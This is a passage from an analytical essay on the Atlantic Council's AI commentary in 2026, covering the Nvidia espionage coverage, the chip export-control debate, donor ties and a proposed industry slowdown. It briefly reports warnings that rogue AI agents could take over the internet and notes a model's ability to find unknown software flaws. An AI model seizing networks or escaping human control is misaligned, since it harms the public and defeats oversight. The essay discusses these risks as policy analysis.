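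Lawmakers in both parties want stricter limits, but by then they were still considering legislation, and the president may oppose them. Nash reports that documents show the administration approving huge chip sales to Chinese companies. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that Trump may have to bargain. The Council's headline about a fight over who controls exports accurately described this situation.

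It is too early to know whether the affair will speed up Chinese chip development. Beijing accused Washington of using the spying claims as a pretext for "technology blockades", the sort of escalation Thibaut had in mind in May. But Xi met Trump again, along with Vladimir Putin, and the Atlantic Council published a Fast Thinking issue on their joint declaration on 19 November. Beijing seems to have remained patient, at least for the first week.

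### A missing "alleged"

In its original description of the 12 November issue, the Council promised to explain what "the Nvidia espionage incident" meant. The same sentence in the series archive has "the alleged Nvidia espionage incident". The original wording presents espionage as fact, but it was an allegation that China denied.

The archive wording may be a correction, since that version of the archive dates from 19 November or later. But the archive and the article page also describe the September summit issue differently, in ways that don't matter, so the editors may have written both versions of the Nvidia sentence at the same time. The original wording is a problem either way, because search engines and social networks often display a page's own description, and people who never opened the article could have seen the version without "alleged".

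Speed makes this kind of mistake more likely, because a hurried editor has to compress a newspaper report, an intelligence assessment and a resignation into a few words. But the mistake was avoidable, since Castro used "alleged" in his first sentence on the same day, and PBS News' *What Huang's resignation mean for chipmakers, AI and U.S. national security* (2026), from that evening, describes Alice Huang as "accused of being a Chinese spy".

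### The dispute over export controls

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects that coverage of this kind takes the value of export controls for granted. The May issue gives him some support, because none of the four experts asked whether the United States was better off with the controls, although Thibaut explained how Beijing was adapting to them. The 24 November headline, about who should control chip exports, also presupposes that they should be controlled.

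Huang has long argued that the controls do harm. Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* that he called them "a failure" in May 2025. EconoTimes reported in *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) that he argued in December 2026 that restrictions could help Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, build a protected market. He said licensed sales would preserve American influence. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since Nvidia believes it could eventually make $50 billion from selling AI chips in China.

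Supporters of the controls argue that advanced chips are hard for China to replace, and that models trained on them can serve its military and intelligence agencies. Mythos's hacking ability makes that concern more concrete than it was in 2022. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), considers it critical to preserve the American lead in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. He also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. But his position partly answers Huang, since a protected market is worth less to Huawei if the company can't get the machines it needs to supply that market.

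Huang's argument requires Chinese companies to keep relying on Nvidia even if they can buy chips freely. Thibaut's assessment in May counts against this, because she thought Beijing might pass up chips that Washington had already approved. If she is right, sales would give China more computing power for a while without making it dependent for long.

Diversion is harder to interpret because large-scale smuggling would mean both that the controls leak and that Chinese buyers badly want the restricted chips. In that case, better enforcement could make a real difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress's Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026) urged lawmakers to press Huang on diversion, counterintelligence and export policy. Senators asked him on 3 December how many chips might have reached China, but McGuire still saw unanswered questions after the hearing.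 It will be difficult to judge how well the controls work until someone can estimate the number of diverted chips.

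## The experts and the national security framing of AI

Most people who comment on AI for the Atlantic Council specialize in security, technology policy or China, which helps explain why they so often discuss chips, hacking and competition with Beijing. Some of the companies they discuss also fund or advise the Council.

### Who comments on AI

The main commentators come from the Council's Technology Programs, led by Graham Brookie. Most of the comments on AI come from three of the five efforts the Council lists under those programs: the GeoTech Center, the Cyber Statecraft Initiative and the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which became known for investigating disinformation. The China specialists work in different parts of the Council, Melanie Hart at the Global China Hub and Kenton Thibaut at the Digital Forensic Research Lab.

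Several regulars came from government. Brookie worked on the National Security Council staff under President Obama, and Tess deBlanc-Knowles worked on AI policy at the White House science office and the National Science Foundation. Hart was a China adviser at the State Department, and Matthew Kroenig served in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Trey Herr, who directs the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, came from Microsoft. Others are nonresident senior fellows, who usually have a main job elsewhere. One is Steven Tiell, who criticized both executive orders.

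Few of these experts are researchers who build and train AI models. Around the start of 2026, an Atlantic Council feature credited its technology experts with "the technical literacy" needed to think about AI's future, but some of their technical judgments soon looked wrong. Emerson Brooking of the Digital Forensic Research Lab expected progress to meet "something that feels like a ceiling" soon. Brookie said AI "cannot produce new information", though he thought it could find novel insights. Within months, Mythos was finding software flaws that nobody had known about. A machine-learning researcher could have been wrong too, but would have been better able to challenge such claims.

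### The commission on AI

The Council's flagship AI project gave the industry a much larger role. A commission worked from October 2025 to June 2026 on how the United States could stay ahead in AI. Its final report, the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), lists nineteen commissioners, in addition to two co-chairs and four honorary co-chairs from Congress. Thirteen of the nineteen worked for technology companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three represented the Council, and the other three came from a law firm, a consultancy and the Mozilla Foundation.

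Frederick Kempe, the Council's president and a commissioner, wrote in an Atlantic Council column that the commission members' companies made up roughly a quarter of US stock market value. He also said the members came from government, academia and industry, although the report lists no commissioner with a university post. When the Atlantic Council (2025) announced the commission, six of the thirteen company representatives had jobs in public policy, government affairs or external affairs.

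Council experts and contributors wrote the chapters. Five of them (deBlanc-Knowles, Raul Brens Jr., Will LaRivee, Matt Petit and Sara Ann Brackett) were also among the ten experts in the roundup on Trump's executive order, which he signed the day after the report came out. Although these five had just finished a project on American competitiveness, they disagreed with one another about the order.

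The large membership may have encouraged vague wording. For instance, the report calls for "calibrated export controls". Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about selling chips to China, but representatives of both could accept that phrase.

### Donors and independence rules

The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) gives a range for each donor's cash contributions in 2025. The table shows some of the technology companies and government bodies listed there.

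| Amount | Technology companies | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | None | Embassy of the United Arab Emirates, US Defense and State departments |
| $500,000–$999,999 | Amazon Web Services | United Kingdom, Norway's foreign ministry |
| $250,000–$499,999 | Google, Accenture | Taiwan's office in the US, US Energy Department |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Amazon.com, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Snowflake | Canada, Lithuania's defense ministry |
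| $50,000–$99,999 | Nvidia, Palantir | Saudi and Kuwaiti embassies, NIST |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Some donors are anonymous, but the Atlantic Council says it allows this for individuals, so an AI company is unlikely to be among them. The top group also includes Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research. Meta gave at least $1 million in 2023, according to the Atlantic Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024), so its contribution fell by at least three-quarters in two years.

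Under the Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the organization takes no positions, and its publications represent their authors' views. Donors must accept the Council's control over the content and conclusions of any project they sponsor. The Council affirms its independence in writing when it accepts gifts of $250 or more. It also has a review process for funding from foreign governments. The Human Rights Foundation's *A Known Unknown* criticizes the Council for taking more than $20 million from such governments over six years.

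These rules address the crudest danger, a donor who dictates a conclusion, but do less about subtler ones, such as an author's reluctance to offend a funder or a company's easier access to the Council's staff. Still, funding alone doesn't show that anyone influenced a comment. The Nvidia coverage also counts against a simple version of the charge, because the description of the November issue omitted "alleged", which was unlikely to help a donor.

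Disclosing connections in the articles themselves would help more than another general rule. In the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, from November 2025, Kempe quoted Jensen Huang's warning that China would win the AI race and promoted the new commission without mentioning that Nvidia had a seat on it. Similarly, NIST was a donor in 2025, and the Council's July 2026 article on the Fable 5 shutdown favored a leading role for NIST's CAISI. Both arguments may be sound, but readers can weigh them better if they know about the connections.

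### AI as "real national power"

A national security framing presents AI chiefly as a matter of threats, defense and competition between states. The Council opens its topic page on AI with this framing, saying that the race is about "who converts AI capabilities into real national power", not about who builds the best chatbot. It adds that success depends on access to AI, public trust and governance, so its idea of power includes much more than weapons.

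Kempe's November column is the fullest statement of this view. He called the contest with China "the most consequential tech race since the dawn of the nuclear age" and argued that its outcome would decide whether democratic or authoritarian values set the world's standards. But he rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The US government ran that project, whereas private companies lead in AI, and Washington can't direct them as Beijing directs Chinese companies.

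The framing also affects how the Council treats other concerns. The commission warned that the United States could not compete effectively if Americans saw AI mainly as a danger to jobs, children, energy bills and the environment, or as an existential risk. It recommended safeguards as well as visible benefits, but it treated the public's distrust as a problem because it slows the country down, although the distrust might also be justified.

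In June 2026, Kempe wrote that the most important debate was whether the United States and its partners could guide an "inevitable advance", and no longer "whether or how fast the technology will advance". Three months later, the heads of the leading AI companies were debating how fast it should advance.

### The case for the framing and its critics

The best argument for the framing is that some of AI's effects are security problems. A model that can break into computer systems matters to intelligence agencies whoever builds it. Governments also use AI to control people. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that China had aggressively developed AI for authoritarian rule while democracies had been slow to develop an alternative. If other countries adopt Chinese systems, they may also adopt some of China's authoritarian practices.

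Critics object more to the idea of a race than to the existence of competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to a 2017 Chinese plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It argues that the race story crowds out useful policy, undermines cooperation and may misrepresent China's aims. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes Washington think tanks as "uncritical supporters" of US policies aimed at China's AI industry. That description is too strong for the Council, whose experts criticize particular policies, though they have seldom questioned the value of export controls in their quick reactions.

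Treating AI as a race makes it easy to overlook some options. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Members would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two sides don't trust each other. The plan may be unrealistic, but a government that considers only how to win won't find out whether it could work.

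Defenders have two replies. The first is that Washington has not accepted the extreme version of the race. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that American officials mostly imagine a general technology race rather than a struggle for survival, and that other worries still get attention. The second is to describe the competition better. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre distinguish at least five races, including one to integrate AI into the economy while managing the disruption. The commission similarly ranked the adoption of AI equal to innovation. This reply answers the charge of oversimplification but not the complaint about cooperation, because it still describes AI as a competition.

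The Council's wider work is also more varied than its slogans suggest. Its July 2025 "Experts react" article on the White House's AI Action Plan covered energy and global governance. That September, the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the Council a grant for an eighteen-month dialogue between the United States and China on high technology.

### The proposal to slow down

In September 2026, the debate over slowing AI development tested the national security framing. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within as little as six months.

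Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. They left important details open, including how big the slowdown would be and what powers outside evaluators working inside the companies would have. David Sacks, a former Trump official (not the China specialist of the same name at CFR), objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to start without waiting for the government.

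Amodei had already accepted part of this objection about China in his proposal, before any think tank commented on it. He wrote that any slowdown in democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies were six months ahead, by his reasoning they could give up as much as six months for safety, but any longer delay would put Chinese developers in front. Chip controls that lengthen the lead would also allow more time for safety work.

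The Council published its Dispatches roundup on the slowdown at 11:38 p.m. Washington time on 13 September, but dated it the 14th. It appeared less than thirty-eight hours after Amodei's essay and nearly two days before CFR and the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, responded. The roundup's title names the two rivals before humanity, though the experts were also asked to address the danger to humanity and the state of the technology. The editors somewhat overstated the companies' statements by calling them "new commitments". Altman had postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, citing safety work, but he and Hassabis had otherwise endorsed a direction rather than a limit.

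Two more Council articles followed within nineteen hours. The Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), in Kempe's column series, called for the threat from frontier AI to top the agenda of the coming summit. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds "Don't count them out either." The Council's position had shifted since June, when Kempe set aside the question of speed. It now treated catastrophic risk as a reason for the two governments to talk, although it still discussed the subject mostly in terms of their rivalry.

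Outside experts were also doubtful. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both leaders seemed uninterested in a slowdown. Martin thought in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives within the industry could prevent one. Leicht and Singer (2026) warned in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, could not keep up with AI. The doubts about Trump and Xi proved right when the summit produced a dialogue but no limits.

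Reactions in Washington and Beijing gave some support to critics of race narratives. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts dismissed both the slowdown and the opposition to it as ways of containing China. Qi writes for Global Times, which is likely to see most American policies as containment. Still, Amodei had made that argument easier by tying the length of the pause to America's lead.

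The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (21 September 2026) discusses the risk with much less emphasis on China. It covers the limits of current testing and of American governance, and its nineteen-minute reading time is about twice that of the roundup.

### From a slowdown to self-regulation

At the end of September, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the debate shifted from whether China would join a slowdown to whether American companies would keep their word. On 1 October, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* pointed out that the accord includes independent evaluators and oversight by company boards but doesn't require companies to adopt either. In it, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, argued that the pledge wouldn't slow anyone down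 until safety failures cost companies more than they gained by racing ahead.

The Atlantic Council published its article on self-regulation the next day and likewise concluded that promises alone would not be enough. This conclusion contradicts Johnson's view that companies can regulate themselves and contrasts sharply with Kit Conklin's praise in June for a voluntary framework.

The September roundup placed the slowdown in the contest between the United States and China, where a company's restraint may help a foreign rival. The October article dealt with competition among American companies, since any company that keeps an expensive promise can lose business to one that doesn't. That problem would exist even if China had no AI industry. Federal enforcement could solve it without an agreement with Beijing, at least for a slowdown shorter than the American lead.
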